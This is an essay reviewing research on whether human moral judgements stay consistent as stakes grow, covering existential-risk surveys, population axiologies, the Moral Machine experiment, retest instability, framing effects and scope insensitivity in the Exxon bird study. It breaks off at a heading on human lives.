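# How consistent human moral judgements are from everyday cases to the far future and astronomically large stakes

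## What it means for moral judgements to stay consistent as the stakes grow

Most people think that saving lives is good and suffering is bad, and they easily apply those judgements to accidents, illnesses and rescues. Philosophers, and more recently psychologists, have asked whether the judgements stay consistent when billions of lives are at stake, when the people affected will live centuries from now, or when a rescue has only a tiny chance of working. Psychologists mostly study what people judge. Philosophers need those findings to work out which judgements deserve trust, because ordinary judgements are a large part of the evidence for moral theories.

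People can agree strongly about a simple rescue case. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a coastguard who, with a storm coming, has time to reach only one of two lifeboats. One holds a single sailor and the other holds five. Taurek argued for tossing a coin, which gives all six sailors an equal chance of rescue. But *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey in which 107 of 109 people chose to save the five.

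People's judgements diverge once the lives at stake belong to possible future people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) described three outcomes to British participants: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then asked which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Fewer living people die in the second step, but it also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards, who could number in the trillions or far more. Among participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the second step worse. This version of the question did not mention future people, so participants had to think of them unaided. The figure was 50% in a group that first read a reminder that humanity could otherwise have a long future, and 77% in a group that read that this future would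 be both long and far better than the present.

### Ordinary and extended cases

The coastguard faces an *ordinary case*, a moral choice in which the size, time and probability are familiar. An *extended case* is the same kind of choice with at least one of these pushed far outside everyday experience. For example, the southern lifeboat might hold five billion people, the sailors might live 500 years from now, or the vessel might have one chance in a billion of arriving.

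A well-controlled experiment would change one of these and hold the others fixed. Arguments about the far future usually change all of them together, and moving further into the future tends to introduce another difference. The people who might live in 500 years do not exist yet, and some of them may never exist, depending on what we choose. Someone who gives a different answer about them may be reacting to the date or to these facts about their existence.

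This literature uses the word "astronomical" fairly literally. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) made a deliberately low estimate of humanity's potential by assuming that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it sustainably at any one time. That gives at least 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) lives of about a century each, which is more than a million times the number of people alive today. Bostrom's other estimates, which allow for settling space or for minds that run on computers, are many orders of magnitude larger.

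### Axiology and expected value

Moving from a count of lives to a claim about what matters requires a theory of which outcomes are better than others, which philosophers call an *axiology*. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example in which two well-known axiologies rank the same outcomes differently. Ten billion people exist, each with a welfare of 1. One option raises all of them to 2. The other leaves them as they are and adds new people whose welfare is 1.5. If it adds 20 billion people, the second option is better on the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, because the total is 40 billion rather than 20 billion. It is worse on the average view, which takes the mean, because the average is about 1.33 rather than 2. It would be worse on that view however many people were added, since the average would always stay below 1.5.

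An axiology ranks outcomes but leaves open what anyone ought to do. Two thought experiments about a runaway trolley illustrate the difference. In one, you can steer the trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a bystander off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People are more willing to turn the trolley than to push the bystander, a finding that *Online panels in social science research* attributes to numerous studies. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the difference lies in the act rather than the outcome. A plain rescue is therefore a better everyday case to compare with a high-stakes one, because comparing the footbridge case with a rescue of a billion people would change both the size of the stakes and the means of saving people.

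*Expected value* is a way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one plan saves 5 people for certain, and another has a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 and otherwise saves nobody, their expected values are 5 and 10 lives. Few people would find that comparison outlandish, even if some would still choose to save 5 for certain.

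Bostrom applies the same multiplication to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Multiplying a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) by 10^16 lives gives an expected value of 10^8, or a hundred million, lives.

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on assumptions that Bostrom lists: lives usually have significant positive value, two similar lives have twice the value of one, and a life's value depends neither on when it occurs nor on whether the person already exists. He calls this a simplified version of one class of moral theories. The assumptions seem harmless in the coastguard's choice, where most of them don't affect the answer, but the conclusion in the extended case depends almost entirely on them.

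### Coherence, agreement and extrapolation

To ask whether moral judgements "stay consistent" is to run together several questions that need different evidence.

One kind of consistency is whether a single person's answers fit together. When they don't, this is called within-person inconsistency. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, by the charity-research group SoGive, describes an example from a survey of 502 UK adults. Respondents compared saving one person today with saving 1, 2, 1,000 or 1,000,000 people who will exist in 500 years. Eight of them preferred saving one future person to saving one present person, but did not keep choosing the future people when their number went up. It is hard to think of a value that would produce that pattern.

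Eight is a small number, but a milder tension was much more common. On a seven-point scale, respondents on average leaned towards agreeing that future generations are "equal in moral importance" to people already alive (4.63). They leaned further towards agreeing that we should prioritise people in need now over those yet to be born (5.02). These views don't quite contradict each other, since a person could think that future people matter just as much and still help the living first because their need is certain.

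Whether each person's moral judgements are consistent is a separate question from whether people agree with each other. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked a US sample to place each of the next 50 generations, at 25 years apiece, inside or outside their circle of moral concern. On average, concern reached zero at 28 generations, or about 700 years from now. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their mean, was 21 generations. With a mean of 28 on a scale from 0 to 50, the largest possible standard deviation is about 25, which would require every respondent to answer either 0 or 50. The average therefore describes rather few Americans. Someone whose concern stops with the living disagrees with someone whose concern extends a thousand years, but both may be consistent in their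 own judgements.

Conversely, everybody can agree on judgements that cannot all be true. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, has several proofs of such conflicts. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) concludes from these proofs that no theory will fit all of our most confident moral judgements.

Judgements can also be consistent under extrapolation, meaning that a principle that fits our answers to ordinary cases also fits our answers to extended ones. Beckstead compares moral theorising to curve fitting in science, where a scientist draws a curve through some measurements to predict the rest. Infinitely many curves pass through any consistent set of points, and they can differ wildly where there are no points. The total and average views are two such curves. When the same people exist whatever we choose,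 the average is the total divided by a fixed number, so the two views rank every pair of options alike. The coastguard's choice is of this kind, if we count each sailor's welfare over a whole life. We therefore can't learn from surveys about lifeboats which view people hold, or whether they hold either. The two views can rank options differently only when the size of the population depends on the choice, and few everyday judgements are about such cases.

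Beckstead recommends giving direct intuition less weight when we expect it to contain a lot of error, and relying more on simplicity and general principles, which is standard advice for noisy data. This helps only to a limited extent, because he also thinks our judgements about general principles are less reliable than most people believe.

### Why an answer might change

Suppose someone would save five sailors over one without hesitation, but is unmoved by Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. The difference may come from her beliefs about the facts rather than her values. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations*, found that a significant part of the public's apparent lack of concern for future people comes from not trusting government action to help them. One reader of SoGive's survey expressed a similar distrust, calling a charity that offers to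 save 500 lives in 500 years for a small donation "definitely a scam". SoGive's question asked which rescue was morally better and didn't mention donations, but respondents may still have had the same doubt.

If the facts are not the problem, there are three possible explanations, and most of the remaining evidence bears on which of them is right.

Someone whose judgement changes as the stakes grow may hold a value that extends to the larger case but fail to apply it. Beckstead defends this reading and lists the biases that would produce it. People respond weakly to the number of lives at stake, care more about victims they can identify, neglect small differences in probability, and favour the near over the distant. All of these biases apply to the far future, so intuition should understate its importance. He expects several of them to shrink when people see the quantities written out and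 compare the options side by side, which makes the explanation testable. Two results from Schubert and colleagues fit it. The reminder in their experiment roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, and participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to give that answer.

**Limited concern.** Alternatively, her concern may really have a limit, in which case her shrug reflects her values accurately. Some philosophical theories include such a limit. On what Beckstead calls a Capped Model, each further thousand years in which humanity flourishes eventually adds less value than the one before, and the total never passes a ceiling. Beckstead argues against such models at length. But insensitivity to numbers is an error only if value keeps growing with the numbers. For someone whose values have a ceiling, adding six zeros to the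 population *should* make little difference. A flat response is therefore no evidence of either an error or a real limit until we know whether she stands by it after reflection, and whether the limit stays in the same place when someone asks in a different way.

In SoGive's survey, 91 of the 502 respondents consistently preferred one life today to 1,000 lives in 500 years, while 218 preferred the future lives, both when there were 1,000 and when there were a million. Both groups seem to have a view. The other 193 answered in other patterns. SoGive's researcher used fifteen categories to describe the whole sample, plus a sixteenth for responses he could not make sense of.

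**Constructed answers.** That untidiness suggests that some people have no settled view and put an answer together on the spot from whatever the question supplies. Before designing the survey, the SoGive researcher talked to a few strangers in coffee shops, who said they felt unable to answer abstract questions about the value of far-future lives but could manage concrete trade-offs. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only about four conversations. SoGive also suspected that its respondents had agreed with both of the opposed statements because people tend to agree with anything that sounds reasonable.

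Older European polls provide weaker evidence for the same point. *Responsibility to future generations* reports that the share of people who endorsed protecting the environment for future generations ranged from 25% to 79% across surveys from 1988 and 2008. In one survey, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while in the other, people chose reasons from a checklist. The surveys were also twenty years apart, so the gap can't be attributed to method alone.

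The extinction experiment is harder to interpret than its headline numbers suggest. A reminder about the long-term future might have led people to consider something they care about but had overlooked, or it might only have cued their answer. Researchers could test this by adding a prompt that pushes the other way, such as a vivid account of how the victims die, and checking whether people settle on an answer after seeing both. The jump to 77% occurred among participants who were told that the future would be wonderful. That is new information about the stakes, and a perfectly consistent person could change her answer on hearing it. Each group also contained different people, so the experiment does not show that any individual contradicted herself.

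The explanation need not be the same for everyone. One person may have a firm limit on something another has never thought about, and a single person may misjudge large numbers but hold deliberate views about the far future.

### Why it matters which explanation is right

Governments already act on guesses about this. Some countries have policies and legislative bodies to protect the interests of future generations, but most, including the United States, do not (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025). When Law, Young and Syropoulos asked people how many future generations elected officials should consider when making laws, the average answer was 16, or about 400 years. If such answers reflect a real limit to people's concern, an official who plans for the next million years is overriding the public. If people misapplied their own values when answering, that official may be serving them better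 than one who follows the polls. And if people made up a number when asked, the public doesn't yet have a view that officials could follow or override.

The question also matters for ethical theory. Tarsney and Thomas describe "arguments from astronomical scale", a family of arguments that one thing matters vastly more than another because it affects vastly more individuals. Many people find the conclusions hard to believe. Whether their disbelief counts against the arguments depends on whether it reflects their values or a failure to grasp the numbers.

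The difference matters most when someone writes down a formula for what is good and then searches hard for whatever scores highest on it. Nothing confines that search to the familiar cases people used to check the formula. It could easily end at an enormous population or a tiny probability, where two formulas that give the same answer in every lifeboat case give opposite answers.

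## How moral disagreement and inconsistency are measured

To say that people agree less about future lives than about lifeboat dilemmas, we need a measure of agreement that works for both. We also need to know how often a person would answer differently if asked again, because this inconsistency accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between people.

### Disagreement between people

The simplest measure of disagreement on a yes/no question is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. If a share p of people say yes, the first person says yes and the second says no with probability p(1 − p). The reverse has the same probability, so the total is 2p(1 − p). A 90/10 split gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A 55/45 split gives 49.5%, close to the maximum of 50%, which an even split gives. For the coastguard survey, the figure is about 3.6%.

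This measure does not depend on which answer is more popular. The 23% and 77% results in the extinction experiment both give about 35%, even though the two groups had opposite majorities. Anyone using the measure should therefore also report the split.

Studies with many questions often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between people answering the same question and D_e is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the answers across all the questions. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more than they would after shuffling. For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers usually weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so the difference between a 1 and a 7 counts much more than the difference between a 3 and a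 4.

The correction can mislead, though. Suppose 90% of people say yes to one question and 90% say no to another. Observed disagreement is 18% on each. The pooled answers are half yes and half no, so D_e is 50% and alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50, or 0.64. If 90% instead say yes to both questions, people disagree just as often, but D_e falls to 18% and alpha drops to zero. Alpha is good for checking whether people's answers distinguish one question from another. Raw pairwise disagreement is the better guide to whether people disagree more when the stakes grow, because alpha could be close to zero even in a survey where nearly everyone approves of every rescue.

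### The Moral Machine

To compare countries, researchers usually estimate each country's average preferences and then measure how far apart the estimates are. In the best-known example, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game about self-driving cars to collect 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

In each round the car is about to crash, and the player chooses which of two groups of one to five characters it should spare. The game varies nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 rounds. One is entirely random, and each of the six character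 attributes is the focus of two others. The software sets the other three attributes at random in every round.

Randomisation lets researchers estimate the effect of one attribute while everything else varies. They call this effect the *average marginal component effect*. For age, it is the probability that players spare the younger characters minus the probability that they spare the older ones, averaged over all the other features of the dilemma. The estimate was 0.49, and since the car always spares one side, players must have spared the younger side about three times in four. Players also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they had only weak preferences between swerving and staying on course, and between passengers and pedestrians.

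An effect of 0.49 could mean that three quarters of players always favour the young and the rest always favour the old, or that every player favours the young three times in four. Players would seriously disagree in the first case but not at all in the second. It is hard to tell from the game's data which is closer to the truth, because the software draws nearly all dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and players almost never see the same one twice.

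To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and standardised the nine effects, rescaling each by how much it varies across countries. They then calculated the Euclidean distance between countries, which is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences, and used an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced a "Western" cluster containing North America and much of Europe, an "Eastern" cluster containing countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and a "Southern" cluster containing Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. In the Southern cluster, the preference for humans over pets was weaker and the preference for women was stronger.

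These clusters do not show that countries disagree strongly. Standardising stretches small differences and shrinks large ones until every attribute varies equally, so two countries can be far apart even though both favour the young. The clustering algorithm also produces clusters whether or not the gaps between them are large. But the differences are not just sampling noise. Countries that were culturally further from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, also tended to be further from it in their choices in the game (a rank correlation of 0.49). Among the 492,921 players who filled in a survey about themselves, no preference reversed direction when the sample was split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

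The players chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. The correlation with culture doesn't rule out bias from this self-selection, because players everywhere may share an interest in technology that their compatriots lack.

A more basic objection is that the game forces a choice, so a player who thinks the car should ignore age must still pick the young group or the old one. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) reported several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent preference for treating lives unequally came from the game's trolley-style dilemmas. The game may therefore rank attributes well by their influence on a forced choice but provide little evidence about whether people want cars to use them.

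Later research raised language as a further difficulty for international comparisons. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples with 9,672 people. People were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, by 0.23 standard deviations. The Moral Machine came in ten languages, so some players presumably read it in a second language. This probably matters little, because the effect appeared mainly in dilemmas about harming someone directly, and the same country clusters emerged among players who relied only on the pictures.

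### Whether people agree with themselves

Researchers can measure within-person inconsistency directly by asking the same people the same question again. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Six to eight days later, the researchers gave them the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

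Participants changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back. The share of ratings that reversed in this way ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. Over half of the participants reversed their judgement on at least one dilemma.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, not far below the 0.70 that psychologists often accept for a questionnaire. But if every participant had rated one point higher the second time, the correlation would be 1 even though every rating had changed. The rate of reversals, about one in seven, is easier to interpret.

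Some participants might have changed their minds for good reasons after thinking about the dilemmas during the week. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, and 241 people gave usable answers. A reasoned change should usually last, but participants who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas. The instability also doesn't seem limited to sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that people's answers to two questionnaires about everyday morality were about as stable as their answers to the dilemmas.

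Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions many times. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On the three easy pairs, over 99% of all choices went to the same patient, and participants stuck to their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they stuck to it 86% to 88% of the time. Someone choosing by coin toss twenty times would score about 59% on this measure, so participants' choices on the hard pairs were inconsistent but far from random.

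People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. The best predictor was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each participant's choices how much weight they gave each feature, and answers were least stable when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. If someone sees two options as almost tied, switching between them is hardly a moral failing, but a forced choice records it as inconsistency.

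Other studies hold the moral question fixed and change how they present it. An order effect occurs when the answer to one case depends on which case came before. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that professional philosophers showed order effects about as large as those of two comparison groups, even though philosophers have known most of these cases for years.

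The follow-up study *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) tested whether expertise and reflection reduce the effect of case order on moral judgements. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated the act of diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path, so the order moved the act from mildly good to mildly bad. Philosophers were no less affected than the other academics. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds. They took about twice as long to answer, but order influenced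 them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on the topic did no better. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed these findings.

People's moral principles may be somewhat more stable than their verdicts on cases. The 2012 study found that the order of cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed. But in the 2015 study, philosophers endorsed the best-known of these principles, the doctrine of double effect, at nearly the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%). The doctrine says that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

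A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same outcome produce different answers. The same philosophers read about a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. In the disease case, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "die", but only 32% did when they were described by how many would "be saved". Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

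The philosophers' 47-point gap is between different people, because these figures include only each participant's first answer. At least 47% of them would presumably have answered differently under the other wording, but the true share could be as high as 89%, since some people may shift in the unusual direction and cancel others out. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, criticise an earlier review's conclusion that about 80% of intuitions are unaffected, because it was based on treating the gap between groups as the share of people whose intuitions change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, also argue that comparisons between groups are not enough to show how far framing affects our judgements.

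McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average framing effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and a statistical correction for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a random person given one wording would lean further towards the answer it favours than a random person given the other wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Framing therefore shifts moral judgements reliably, but the typical effect is smaller than the famous disease example suggests.

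Researchers also disagree about whether the two wordings mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" might suggest *at least* 200, which would make it sensible to prefer the safe option under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect people's second answers as much as their first, but second answers moved towards the answers typical of the wording participants had seen first. I think this reply is fairly good for this case, but it would need to be checked for each of the other scenarios in the literature.

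### Separating noise from disagreement

Retest data make it possible to work out how much of the disagreement in a survey is noise. Suppose each person says yes with some personal probability q, which might be 100% for one person and 60% for another. If we ask her twice, and she doesn't simply remember her first answer, she contradicts herself with probability 2q(1 − q). This has the same form as the measure for two people, and a little algebra connects them:

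2p(1 − p) = the average of 2q(1 − q) + 2 × the variance of q

The left side is the disagreement between two random people. The first term on the right is how often people contradict themselves, and the second is how much their lasting tendencies differ.

The 55/45 split has a pairwise disagreement of 49.5%. If individuals also change their answers about half the time on retest, the last term is zero, which means that everyone has the same slight lean towards yes and the disagreement is noise rather than a conflict of values. If nobody changes their answer, the population contains two settled camps. A single survey would give the same 55/45 result in both cases.

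| Case | Two people disagree | One person reverses | Lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 split, settled views | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
| 55/45 split, settled views | 49.5% | 0% | 49.5 points |
| 55/45 split, everyone wavering | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0 points |
| Hardest-fought kidney pair | 49.8% | about 19% | about 30 points |

The last row is a rough calculation from the kidney study. Choices on one pair split 52.9% to 47.1%, and participants stuck to their usual choice 86.4% of the time on average. Allowing for variation between participants in this rate, two answers from the same person would differ about 19% of the time. Around two fifths of the apparent disagreement was therefore noise, and the rest came from people leaning in different directions.

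Boerstler and colleagues made a related comparison using statistical models of each participant's choices. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person predicted the same choice for 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. The difference is small partly because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. Even an artificial respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly scored only 88.6% across sessions. The models of different people were also fitted to all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy and probably made different people look more alike than they are.

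The extinction experiment had no such retest. Participants who read a reminder about humanity's long future split evenly, which is the most disagreement a question with two answers allows. That split could mean that half of them firmly believed extinction is uniquely bad, or that most of them were torn.

### Comparing ordinary cases with extended ones

Researchers also rarely ask about ordinary and extended cases in the same way. Respondents to the coastguard survey made a choice, while respondents to the survey on concern for future generations gave a number of generations. We can't directly compare the spread of those numbers with the coastguard survey's 3.6%. We could turn the second survey into a yes/no question by asking whether respondents care about people 700 years from now. But the amount of disagreement would then depend on the date we picked, and would be greatest at the date by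 which half of the respondents had stopped caring.

Answers also depend on the elicitation method, the way a researcher asks for a judgement, and even a perfect conversion would not remove this effect. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants in total. Which of two acts people judged more moral could reverse when the researchers switched between tasks that should have been equivalent. Changing the question can also shift answers about future lives. So if people choose between lifeboats but rate future generations on a scale, a difference in their answers may be due entirely to the change in method.

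Factual disagreement is harder to remove in extended cases. Suppose everyone in a survey would support a plan if they believed it would help people in 500 years, but only half believe it would. They would split evenly on whether to support it, and pairwise disagreement would reach 50% without any difference in values. The Moral Machine avoided this problem by stipulating exactly who would die. Players can accept such a stipulation about a car crash, but they would find it much harder to accept one about a rescue 500 years from now. Researchers can instead ask people how likely they think the plan is to work, and measure disagreement among those who give similar answers.

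People who share values and factual beliefs might still disagree. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue that anyone with limited time and attention must trade off how many affected parties to consider against how far to trace the consequences. One person might consider a policy's effects on every group but only over the next decade, while another traces its effects on a single group over centuries. This argument is theoretical, not an experimental finding, but such shortcuts plausibly matter more when a case involves billions of people over thousands of years.

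Retesting identifies some respondents who have no prior view, but it can miss those who construct the same answer each time from the same cues in the question. Someone who has never thought about the year 2500, for example, may base their answer on the same number in the question in March and again in April. To detect this, researchers have to change the cues between occasions as well as repeat the question.

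A proper test would therefore put ordinary and extended versions of the same choice to the same people, and change only one thing at a time. For example, it might raise the number of people in the larger lifeboat from five to five thousand to five billion, and separately move the rescue from today to 50 and then 500 years ahead. It would:

1. use the same response format throughout, with options for "equally good" and "no view", and then repeat the exercise in a second format;
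2. ask each question at least twice, on different days, sometimes with the same wording and sometimes with a different wording or order;
3. record what respondents believe about the facts, including whether they accept the numbers and probabilities in the question.

Researchers could then calculate disagreement and self-reversal at every step and see which grows. If disagreement rose while reversals stayed rare, people would have stable but conflicting values about the extended case. If both rose, much of the new disagreement would be noise.

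No study found so far meets this standard. The kidney study repeated its questions, but only about ordinary cases. The SoGive survey asked the same respondents about different numbers of future lives, but only on one occasion and always about lives 500 years ahead. The extinction experiment gave each version to different people. A study that meets the standard looks feasible, at least for a handful of questions, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong started with 461 recruits and still had 241 usable participants after three rounds.

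## Whether judgements track the number of lives at stake

The most direct way to extend an ordinary case is to add victims while keeping the date and probability the same. If concern is proportional to numbers, rescuing 200,000 should matter 100 times as much as rescuing 2,000. A judgement's *scope sensitivity* is the degree to which it responds to such a change. The best-known evidence that people lack scope sensitivity comes from an oil company-funded survey about birds.

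### The bird study

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Much of the harm was to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such harm using *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to check whether the method was accurate.

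In one experiment in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls. The questionnaires described migratory waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and a proposed rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for the covers. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random, which differed only in how many birds the covers would save.

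| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl, as respondents read it | Median answer | Mean answer | Mean if proportional to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $25 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $25 | $78 | $800 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $25 | $88 | $8,000 |

The means usually quoted from the study, $80, $78 and $88, are accurate but leave out 29% of the questionnaires. Of the 350 that the researchers dropped, 206 contained no usable number and 95 gave zero for what looked like a protest reason, such as that the household shouldn't have to pay. The other 49 gave amounts that were implausibly large for the respondent's income or that distorted the statistical analysis. The researchers also estimated the means with models that accounted for things like respondents' age and whether they hunted. One model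 gave $57, $58 and $70, and another gave $76, $74 and $117. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that neither the raw answers nor the modelled ones rose reliably with the number of birds.

### From three averages to a curve

A simple curve for describing such answers is value = k × N^a, where N is the number of victims and k is a constant that cancels out when we compare two cases. If a is 1, concern is proportional to numbers. If a is 0, numbers make no difference. Economists call a the *scope elasticity*. For the bird study,

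a = ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095/4.605 ≈ 0.02.

Fitting a line to the logarithms of all three means gives the same slope, because the middle version is halfway between the others on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is imprecise because answers varied a lot between people, and a rough 95% range calculated from that spread is −0.05 to 0.10. The two sets of modelled means give slopes of 0.04 and 0.09, and all of these values are far below 1.

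With a at 0.02, doubling the number of victims increases their total value by only about 1.4%, and doubling the value would take about 350 trillion times as many victims. If we apply the same curve to people, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives matter about 2.1 times as much as a single life. His calculation counts each life equally, which makes a 10^-8 reduction in existential risk worth a hundred million lives, but on this curve the same reduction is worth about 2 × 10^-8 of one life.

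This extrapolation is unreliable because three averages that cover a hundredfold range fit a power law, a curve with a ceiling and a flat line about equally well, and these disagree about what happens at 10^16. The power law also has strange implications for small numbers. In the coastguard's choice, it implies that saving five sailors is worth only 3% more than saving one. The survey in which 107 of 109 people saved the five can't rule this out, since any positive exponent a ranks five above one. But the power law also implies that the coastguard should save one sailor for certain rather than take a 96% chance of saving all five, and probably few of those 107 people would agree.

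### Disputes about the bird study

Exxon stood to gain from the result, which is an obvious reason to question it. The researchers' recollections of the company's role differ somewhat. In forewords to the second edition (2010), Kevin Boyle wrote that the team chose its questions "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon", while William Desvousges recalled that the team was responding to a list of topics the company wanted studied. Desvousges also wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test. The design is simple enough for anyone to repeat, so later studies are a better way to check the result than examining anyone's motives.

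The wording is a more serious problem. Respondents read each number of birds next to a percentage, and someone who attended to the percentages would have seen almost no difference between the first two versions, "much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent". The wording doesn't explain why respondents offered so little more money for 2 percent.

Respondents may also have guessed what the programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, as people often did in focus groups and pretests. All three versions proposed covering waste-oil ponds with nets, so anyone who guessed the cost had little reason to give a higher figure for 200,000 birds. The researchers added a sentence in bold type to discourage such guesses, but the final question still asked about "higher prices for wire-net covers", and it is unclear how well the warning worked.

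Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defends surveys of this kind more generally. He accepts that some show no sensitivity to scope but blames avoidable faults in their design. Respondents may doubt that the programme will deliver what it promises, or treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger. They may also not accept that two versions of a programme differ in the way described. For example, if one group can pay to protect a habitat for five endangered species and another for only two of them, the second group may reason that saving the habitat will save all five.

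Carson also checked an earlier finding, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people in Toronto would pay "only slightly" more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50%. He also counted over 30 tests in which independent groups valued different amounts of a good, and argued that critics had overlooked most of them.

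Newer evidence is less favourable to his side. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, found that 49% of studies from 1987 to 2001 failed a scope test, as did 59% of those from 2001 to 2016. Better survey practice should have lowered the failure rate. Among 21 studies that allowed the calculation, nine had elasticities below 0.10 and only three were above 0.5. The bird study is therefore at the low end, but so are several others.

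A study passes the usual scope test if the larger good attracts more money by a statistically significant margin, so a study with a large enough sample could pass with an elasticity of only 0.02. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for studies whose results could show whether the increase was big enough, and found three. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) note in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that an official panel that reviewed the method after the Alaskan spill listed "inadequate responsiveness" among the faults that make a survey unreliable. But economists don't agree on what would be adequate. Carson points out that economic theory predicts only the direction of the difference, and that predicting its size takes strong extra assumptions.

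### Human lives

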